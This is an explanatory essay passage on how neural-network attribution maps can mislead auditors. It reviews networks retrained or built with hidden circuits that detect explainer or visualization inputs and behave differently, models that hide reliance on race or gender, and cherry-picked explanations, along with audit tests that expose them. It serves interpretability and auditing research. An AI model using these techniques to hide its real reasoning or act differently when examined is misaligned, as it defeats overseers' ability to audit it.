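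The gradient satisfies the requirement because a function has the same slope however one computes it. Suppose one network doubles its input and then triples the result, while another multiplies the input by six in a single step. By the chain rule, the first network's slope is $2 \times 3 = 6$, the same as the second's. Integrated gradients also satisfy the requirement because they are computed from gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as satisfying it too. LRP does not, because it replaces slopes with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so its result depends on the intermediate steps.

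Grad-CAM does not satisfy it either. Viering and colleagues added a constant feature map to a network. The altered network gives every image the same scores as the original, apart from rounding, but its heatmap is flat. This happens because Grad-CAM explains how the score depends on the last feature maps, not on the image, and the altered network has a different dependence on those maps. If the added map rose by 0.001 everywhere, every unit in the next layer would rise by $0.001 \times 100 \times 49 = 4.9$. The flat heatmap therefore describes the later layers correctly, but it misrepresents how the photograph led to the score, because no image can raise the added map.

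When two networks compute the same function and Grad-CAM gives them conflicting maps for the same photograph, at least one map must be wrong as an account of that function. We can't tell from implementation invariance which one is wrong, and both could be. We do know that the constant map is wrong, because it is the same for every photograph while the network's answers differ, so it can't explain the differences.

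In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) built a test in which we can tell which map is wrong. They put four photographs into a two-by-two grid and gave each its own classifier, with no connection to the other three. When one classifier is explained, any attribution to the other three photographs is therefore an error. A version of LRP that counts only positive contributions made almost no such errors. They then inserted a layer with two extra units. Each sums the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so that their effects cancel in the next layer. If a unit there used to receive 5, it now receives $5 + 95 - 95 = 5$, and the network's outputs stay the same. But this version of LRP leaves out the $-95$, so it assigns 95% of the relevance to the positive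 unit and, through it, to the disconnected photographs. Nearly all of the attribution moved to these photographs, even though they cannot affect the score.

Sarpong and Commey warn that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Their warning applies when two methods disagree about one network. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. But a difference in axioms can't explain why a single method gives two answers for the same function.

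When a developer adds the same term to every logit, the gradient of a logit correctly describes the new logit, but the probabilities stay the same. Users want to know why the network made its prediction, and that prediction is the same before and after the change, so two different logit maps cannot both explain it.

### Networks that agree only on real data

Viering and colleagues ask whether implementation invariance should extend to networks with extremely similar predictions. If it did, even the gradient would violate it, because their sawtooth changes each logit by less than 0.01 but changes its slope by 100. The theorem of Anders and colleagues covers networks that agree exactly on all real data and still have very different gradients.

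The manipulated map is right in one sense, since the new gradient accurately describes the new function. In the manipulated loan model of Anders and colleagues, the gradient is 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. If a clerk raised an applicant's income entry by 0.01 and left the taxes alone, the score would rise by about 4. But a real applicant with 0.01 more income has also paid 0.004 more in taxes, so the score rises by only $4.001 - 4 = 0.001$. The scores of a man and a woman with the same income differ by 1.8. Readers who conclude from the gradient that money matters and gender hardly does are therefore wrong about the bank's decisions on real applicants.

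The mistake is in treating the numbers as measures of importance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that attribution methods compute mathematical properties of a model, and that calling such a property "importance" requires a separate argument. That argument fails for the loan model. The original and manipulated models give every real applicant the same score, so whatever explains the decisions on real applicants must be the same for both.

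### Removing the highlighted pixels

The objection is hardest to answer for networks that someone has retrained, because some of their predictions on real data have changed too. Heo and colleagues answered it with a perturbation test. One divides an image into regions, ranks them by a map, and alters them one after another, starting with the highest. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the average fall in the score is

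$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

which researchers call the area over the perturbation curve. If the score goes from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3, the falls are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the average is 0.3. A worse ranking might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with an average of 0.1.

One test used a DenseNet121 trained with the top-k penalty, which lowers the Grad-CAM scores of the positions that the original map ranked highest. The test altered regions of 10,000 validation images in the order given by the original network's map, in the order given by the manipulated network's map, and at random, and tracked the output scores of both networks. With the original map's order, the two networks' scores followed almost identical curves. With the manipulated map's order, both networks' scores fell less than with a random order.

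Removing the regions that the manipulated network's new map highlights hurt the network's performance less than removing random regions. If the network had started to rely on the highlighted regions, removing them should have hurt it more. The smaller drop is what one would expect if the map had changed but the network had not, because the penalty pushes the most important regions to the end of the ranking. An auditor can also use this comparison, because it doesn't require the original network.

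However, this is one of the 24 manipulated networks, and Heo and colleagues did not report the same test for the maps that highlight the frame or for the swap of elephants and firetrucks. The curves are also averages, so some images could behave differently. The network was not quite the same after the manipulation, as its accuracy had fallen from 74.4% to 73.1%. The test supports the claim that the network still depends on the same regions, but not the stronger claim that it reaches its predictions in the same way.

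*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) provides some independent evidence that the manipulated map is the wrong one. Networks were trained on an altered version of MNIST so that their gradients matched a patch in the top left corner, without loss of accuracy. Gradient-based maps for these networks did significantly worse in a perturbation test than those for ordinary networks. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable, although the training targeted only the gradient.

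Piland and colleagues, who also trained networks to highlight the border, reject deletion and insertion tests for this purpose. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and insertion restores them to a blank or blurred image. The researchers argue that these tests measure how sensitive an explanation is to changes in the pixels, whereas the manipulation concerns activations inside the network. They therefore measured only how much each map differed from the one before manipulation.

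That measure suits their question of how stable different explanation methods are, but it can't show whether the network's reasons changed, because a map would also move if the network had really begun to rely on the border. Deletion gives some evidence, though imperfect, of what the network depends on. The better argument on their side is that a manipulator preserves the predictions on natural images, while deletion and insertion test the network on unnatural ones. A developer could in principle train the network to respond to altered images in a way that agrees with the false map, much as the two-branch models did with LIME and SHAP. Heo and colleagues did not train their network against the test, so this does not undermine their result, but a map that does well in the test may still be false.

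Other work gives more reasons to distrust a good score:

- *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that deleting or blurring pixels, or replacing them with the average colour, can make a network predict classes that have nothing to do with the image. In many cases the existing tests could not rank attribution methods meaningfully.
- *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM outperforms leading methods on existing measures.
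- *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three settings that one must choose in such a test, and shows that one can manipulate the evaluation through them.

Zhou and colleagues also point out a logical problem with testing a feature's importance by removing it. Suppose a network can recognise a dog by either its head or its tail. In a photograph that shows both, removing the head does not change the prediction, so the test would rate the head as useless.

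Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show how a map can earn a high score without reflecting the original decision. They searched directly for the map with the best insertion score and beat every other method, but the resulting maps were noisy fragments. They then identified the feature maps in the last block that supported the prediction on the intact image, by switching them off one at a time until the probability had halved. When they repeated the insertion test with those feature maps switched off, 79% to 82% of the score remained, so the selected pixels mostly produced the prediction by a route that the network had not needed for the intact image. They conclude that control over the output is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient.

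These findings give much more reason to doubt a good score than a bad one. Heo and colleagues found that the manipulated map did worse than chance, which the tricks for inflating a score can't explain. Damage from unnatural images could explain it, but the random order controls for part of that damage because it alters as much of the image. Perturbation tests are still common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scored maps on 1,000 images by subtracting the deletion result from the insertion result, and used two kinds of perturbation because the choice can affect the result.

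### Planting a feature that the network must use

It would be better to know in advance what a network relies on, and Zhou and colleagues arranged this by changing the training data. Their motivating example is a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its X-ray images. Most cancer cases come from there, so a network may learn to read the timestamp, but it could also use medical signs. Adding a timestamp to the data therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. They found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, in which the background of each photograph gave away whether it showed a dog or a bird. A network could ignore the background and still do well by looking at the animal.

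Their remedy is to randomly reassign the original labels. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a network that uses only the original content can be right at most a fraction $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time. With $r = 0.5$, the original content doesn't help predict the label. They then add an artefact to the images whose new label is positive. A network with high accuracy must be using the presence or absence of the artefact.

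They trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 type, each on photographs of two similar bird species and with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. Seventy percent of them had an accuracy above 95%. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching that by guessing is below one in $10^{40}$. The attribution that falls inside the altered region $F$ is

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|},$$

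and for these networks it should be close to 100%. Of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), SHAP did best. It put 69% of the attribution inside the region, which on average covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored 40%. The presence of a watermark was often easier to detect than its absence, so a user could be misled about the reason for a negative answer.

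The share of attribution inside the artefact's region should also rise during training, as accuracy rises and the networks rely more on the artefact, but only SHAP on watermarks showed this consistently. When Zhou and colleagues made the artefacts less visible, no method became reliably better at finding them, although people most need these methods for artefacts that are hard to see.

For $r$ above 0.5 the network may use both the birds and the artefact, and Shapley values give a standard for how to divide the credit. Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the network is always right. The artefact alone gives an accuracy of 1, the bird alone at most 0.7, and neither gives 0.5. The artefact's share is at least

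$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.7)\big]}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8 .$$

SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other artefacts, and the other methods mostly did not follow it.

Zhou and colleagues did the same with text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

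These networks were trained without any attempt to manipulate their explanations, so the low scores are faults of the explanation methods. The original map is therefore not ground truth either. A manipulated map isn't false just because it differs from the original, and comparing the two heatmaps is not enough to dismiss a developer's defence.

Later benchmarks have extended the idea. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small handmade models whose correct attributions relative to a baseline can be calculated. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses models built to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, in which the sensitive column is known to determine the output. Its measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block that reveals the class to a share of the training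 images, which ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. It then checks whether the attribution to the real content falls as the network comes to depend on the block.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that people mean by ground truth. One is which features determine the label in the world, and the other is which features influence the model, even if it has learned something spurious. Only the second can decide whether a map is faithful. They measure it by removing a component $S_j$ from the input and recording the change,

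$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

With artificial data, researchers can remove a bird's wings and still have a clean picture, which avoids the main weakness of perturbation tests. They did this for black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used methods.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that had learned to use a watermark with networks that had not. The networks were trained to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In one version of the data the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another it was on half of all images, and in a third it was on none. The table gives the networks' performance as the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat.

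| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of all images | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

We know the networks in the top row used the watermark because they did much worse when it stopped being informative. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the way the network had been trained explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures. Some attribution to the watermark may be legitimate even in the other networks, since a network can use it to work out what lies underneath.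 But a user could have told from the test scores, and not from the maps, which networks had learned the shortcut.

Planted features would also be the clearest way to test a manipulation. One would train a network on a task that requires a known feature, manipulate the network's map, and check that its accuracy is still higher than it could be without that feature. Pruthi and colleagues came close to this with attention. Their networks still identified gender almost perfectly from pronouns that received practically no attention weight. Heo and colleagues and Dimanov and colleagues used natural data, where it is harder to rule out that the network came to rely on something else.

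### Changing the sensitive attribute

This line of research began with the suspicion that a network uses race or gender. An auditor can test this more directly by changing only the sensitive entry in a person's record and running the network again to see whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend such pairs of inputs whenever the auditor knows in advance which feature to look for.

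The test detects the reliance that several of the earlier manipulations hide. For an applicant with no schooling beyond the minimum, changing the entry for race in the income model moves the probability of a high income from 27% to 73%. This happens in the original model, in the version with a flat slope at 0 and 1, and in the version where the developer added the same term to both logits, although the attribution for race is zero in the last two. In the loan model, changing the entry for gender exposes the discrimination whether or not the bank has added the redundant tax column. The gradient measures how the score reacts to a tiny change in gender, which gives a value no applicant can have, while the test switches between values that applicants do have.

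The auditor has to run the test personally, because a provider can choose which true explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a lender that explains refusals by naming a change that would have led to approval. If belonging to a different demographic group would have led to approval, the lender can instead say that doubling the applicant's income would have, which is also true. Some software for generating such explanations lets the provider choose which features they may mention. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that there are several ways to detect this kind of deception, but nobody can rule it out completely.

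Changing a record can also make it unrealistic. In the Adult data, changing "male" to "female" may leave a woman listed as a husband, and a model with a detector could flag the record as a test and apply its harmless rule. If the auditor also changes "husband" to "wife", the record is realistic again, but the result no longer shows the effect of the gender column alone. The test also misses discrimination that works entirely through other columns, as with the bank that reconstructs gender after deleting the gender column. To find that, the auditor would have to compare the decisions on real men and women.

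Photographs have no column to change, but one can add or remove a watermark. This test works only for artefacts that someone already suspects, and as Zhou and colleagues note, for almost all data sets nobody can list every artefact in advance, which is why people turn to attribution maps.

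## Do networks that nobody has manipulated have the same problem?

Networks that nobody has manipulated could still produce misleading maps, though less conspicuously than the manipulated networks in the earlier sections, because training leaves many of a network's slopes undetermined and because the explanation method itself may be at fault. The manipulated networks show that an accurate network can have misleading maps, but not that ordinary training produces such a network. Heo and colleagues needed an extra penalty to push heatmaps to the edge of the image, and Viering and colleagues needed an extra feature map to show a smiley. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce either result by accident.

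### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An explanation of a network should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests that don't require knowing the correct attributions. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps at each step with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely distributed ImageNet classifier. In the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

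Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. So did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions lost all relation to the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the photographed bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. On an MNIST digit, this multiplication blanks out the black background, so even a random gradient produces a speckled picture of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one even when the network was trained on random labels.

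They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network at all. The pictures looked strikingly similar. A network with one small filter $w$, whose activations are added up to give the score, shows how this can happen. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

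where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky the filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so all the slopes are equal. Near an edge the pattern of active positions changes, and the slopes change with it. The edges appear in the map even if $w$ is random.

Some explanation methods can also mislead on networks that nobody has manipulated. Guided backpropagation, for example, would produce a crisp outline of a bird even if the network had not used the bird, so the outline is not evidence that it did.

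Passing the tests is much weaker evidence, because the tests show only whether a map depends on the network, and a manipulated map does. Grad-CAM passed, but Heo and colleagues moved its heatmaps to the frame of the image. Their manipulation works only because the heatmap responds to the weights. A map that didn't respond to the weights couldn't be falsified this way, but it would explain nothing.

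### Disputes about the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images confounds the weight test, so a method that fails it may not be flawed. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps may therefore agree because of the image rather than the method.

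They therefore designed tasks in which the right map is different from the obvious one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and on the pairs it highlighted the photograph that mattered. They show this with example pictures and did not measure it over many images. They conclude that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

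*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the weight test to rank methods. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their pixels vary together. Random noise does not vary together with anything, so a method that returned only noise would score very well on the test. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

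Their other objection is that randomizing the upper layers doesn't erase everything from the layers below. Suppose a lower layer has ten strong activations, each at least five times as large as any of ten weak ones. If the weights above are random, the chance that the weak group contributes more than the strong one to a positive sum is at most about 6%. The regions that excited the lower layers therefore still dominate the output, and a faithful map should show them. In a ResNet, where connections skip over layers, randomizing a single layer barely changed the map, but the logits also stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so there was no reason to expect a large change.

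Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a perturbation test that replaced image patches with blurred copies. Because perturbation tests have weaknesses, this result does not establish that guided backpropagation is reliable. Binder and colleagues recommend the weight test only for checking whether randomization changes the map at all. They also report an objection by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass the test only if one keeps the signs of the attributions. Researchers still use the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it on VGG16 as a complementary diagnostic and notes its known shortcomings.

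### Why some methods redraw the input

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both guided backpropagation and the version of LRP that counts only positive weights. Both methods leave out negative terms in the backward pass.

Take the input $(1, 0)$ and three hidden units with the weights $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$. All three are active, because their weights point roughly the same way as the input. ReLU switches off any unit whose weights point the opposite way, so it contributes nothing. Suppose the signals that come back from the output are −1, 1 and 1. The gradient is

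$$-(1,1) + (1,0) + (1,-1) = (1,-2),$$

which points mostly away from the input. If one drops the negative signal, the result is $(1,0) + (1,-1) = (2,-1)$, which is much closer to the input's direction. With many units, the deviations to either side cancel and the map becomes a copy of the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Since the argument needs no learned weights, it also explains why these maps survive the weight test.

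They interpret such a map as a picture of the input information the network uses, not as a score for each pixel. That is hard to reconcile with their own theorem, because an untrained network would produce the same picture even though it has learned nothing.

### From a built circuit to an ordinary network

The closest anyone has come to carrying a deliberate deception over to an unmodified network concerns feature visualization, where software generates the image that excites a chosen unit most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first built a network that defeats it. They started from Inception-V1 and picked, for example, the output unit for feathers, $F$, and another unit that responds to doughnuts, $D$. They then trained a detector $E$ that gives 1 for natural photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualization. A few more units combine these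 signals:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is a large constant. Suppose $k$ is 1,000 and a photograph gives $F = 12$ and $D = 3$. Since $E = 1$, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 12, so the new unit $A$ behaves like the feather unit. While the software is generating an image, $E$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, so the finished picture shows a doughnut. The same trick can make the picture show the Mona Lisa.

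Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the detector is only 99.49% accurate. Like the two-branch models that deceive LIME and SHAP, the network detects the explainer's inputs and processes them differently. A second method, which needs no detector, made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing accuracy. It adds units that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at higher activations, which generated images usually cause.

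They then asked whether an ordinary network also processes generated images differently from photographs. They generated an image for each class from an unmodified Inception-V1 and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. For example, if the activations for two cat photographs correlate at 0.5 in some layer, and those for a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph correlate at 0.3, then a generated cat whose activations also correlate at 0.3 with those for a cat photograph scores 0.

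In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0, meaning that the activations for a generated image of a cat were about as similar to those for real cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third, and even there similar activations don't prove that the signal took the same path through the network.

So a network that nobody tampered with also handles two kinds of input on two different paths, which is the condition that the circuit exploits. Each picture may still correctly show what excites its unit most, but it is weaker evidence of how the network handles photographs. The experiment covers one network and only the units of its last layer, where the correct answer is known, and it doesn't test attribution directly. The parallel is closest for LIME and SHAP, which query the network on altered inputs, and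 for integrated gradients, whose path starts at a black image. It is weaker for a gradient map, which describes the network at a real photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the extremes of an unknown function give little information about the rest of it. If someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that cause them, no rule for predicting its activation on a new image has a better guarantee than always guessing the midpoint between the two. They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis.

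### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of ordinary models. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what a user can safely infer from any one method.

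Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The user wants to know how the model behaves near one input, for instance whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of a loan. Such a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the user recognises each of them, in the worst case over all models that fit. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule the user might apply,

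$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both measures, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. The applicant's value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Models A and B both give the applicant a score of 1 and the baseline a score of 0. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the score rises with the feature in model A and falls in model B. Outside that range, both models are piecewise linear. By completeness, the attribution is $1 - 0 = 1$ in both models, even though raising the feature slightly would increase the applicant's score under model A and decrease it under model B. We can also change model A away from 0.8 so that the baseline scores 1. The attribution then drops to 0, although the model's scores near the applicant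 are unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. The theorem shows that methods satisfying completeness and linearity can leave these questions unanswered. It does not prove that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarize it.

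Like the built networks, models A and B only show that the problem can occur, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how often it does. For the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, evaluated at $x = 1$ with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ordinary neural networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For individual features, they varied the value by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it reacted strongly. They checked how well the attributions predicted these results. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images.

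This is the strongest evidence that attributions can mislead on networks nobody has manipulated. The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, though, so it does not show that heatmaps of whole regions are equally uninformative. People seldom read a heatmap to learn what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter.

The theorem does not cover several cases. In a linear model, every method recovers the behaviour exactly. The gradient shows the effect of sufficiently small changes. Somebody who knows more about the data or the training might also be able to rule out models like B.

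The user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Suppose one wants to know whether the output moves by at least $\epsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$, and the model's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ random queries the chance of detecting such a reaction is at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

and there are no false alarms. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give 92%. The cost rises steeply when features act together. For ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to get above 90%.

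### Have maps exposed real faults?

The same problem has appeared in networks that nobody manipulated. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP maps to find that a classifier trained on a standard photo collection recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse pictures. That classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. In 2020 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined standard convolutional networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The maps highlighted markings outside the lungs, and the networks did worse on images from other hospitals. In both cases the researchers suspected a fault from the map and confirmed it with a different test.

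The best-known example is weaker evidence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they had chosen the training photographs to make it do so.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such discoveries are reliable. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, marking one class in each collection with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to images from other classes changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

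The maps revealed the tag to people who knew about it and looked at tagged images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the faulty networks' maps of hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map, so a user could easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to people who knew about it.

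A developer who doesn't know about the tag may be looking at images without one. On those images, the maps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The 2022 paper treats this as a failure to alert the developer. But its own scale classes 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the four methods did give noticeably different maps. The developer still has nothing to compare them with, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag.

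Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible giveaways. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept named by the user affects a class, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median answers.

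| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been warned. That is true if success means rejecting the faulty network, but SmoothGrad lowered the recommendation from 4 to 3, so its maps caused some doubt. Only warned participants with TCAV rejected the faulty network.

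Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people can't see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the giveaway. They then trained another classifier to tell, from integrated gradients maps alone, which kind of network a map came from. They tested it on networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time. On one image collection it was right for 72% to 83% of the maps, and on the other for 99% to 100%. On the second collection it was still right for at least 98% when the image had no giveaway and belonged to an unaffected class, and those maps showed nothing a person could have recognised as a sign of the fault.

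The two studies are compatible, because a difference that a classifier can learn from thousands of examples may not be visible in one heatmap. But Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks, and the faulty ones had the same giveaway as those in the test. Developers don't have this advantage in practice, because they would already need to know what the fault was to train 70 networks with it.

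## What can an auditor or a user conclude from an attribution map?

A developer who doubts a map can run the network on other inputs, but a customer or regulator often can't. The value of a map to them depends on what they can check it against. For manipulations from the earlier sections, the table lists the minimum access an outsider would need to notice that something is wrong.

| Manipulation | Least access | What gives it away |
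|---|---|---|
| Constant map or smiley, Viering and colleagues | maps for several images | the maps are identical |
| One rule for people and another for queries, Slack and colleagues | queries and real records | answers to queries clash with decisions about similar people |
| Race hidden by a term in both logits, or by a flat slope at 0 and 1 | queries | changing the race entry changes the output |
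| Redundant tax column, Anders and colleagues | queries | changing the gender entry changes the output |
| Heatmaps moved by retraining, Heo and colleagues | queries and maps | removing highlighted regions hurts less than removing random ones |
| Text classifier with a facade, Wang and colleagues | queries and maps | deleting the highlighted word should barely change the output |
| Sticker that changes the heatmap, Viering and colleagues | weights | the network contains an extra branch and a detector |

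Queries are enough for most of these, provided the examiner suspects a particular feature or has a map to test.

### Someone who receives only a decision and an explanation

A bank that refuses a loan can send an explanation that hides the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a bank to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. They prove that a single explanation cannot expose the lie, even if the stated reason has to be true of the person and consistent with the decision.

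In their proof, $x_l$ stands for the features that the company may use, $x_d$ for the forbidden ones, and $C$ for the model that really decides. After each decision the company looks for a second model $C'$ that uses only permitted features and agrees with the decision for this one person:

$$C'(x_l) = C(x_l, x_d).$$

The company then explains $C'$. Such a model is easy to find. Every yes-or-no rule on the permitted features has an opposite, and exactly one of the two gives the answer the company needs for any given person, so half of all such rules will work.

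In one example, a club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and gives the disguise as the reason, but lets in a 49-year-old in the same disguise. A fair rule could explain either decision alone, but not both. If the two guests compare their cases, they can prove that the club also used something besides the disguise. However, failing to find such a pair proves very little.

This deception requires no manipulated network. The real model's attribution map may be entirely faithful, but the customer never sees it.

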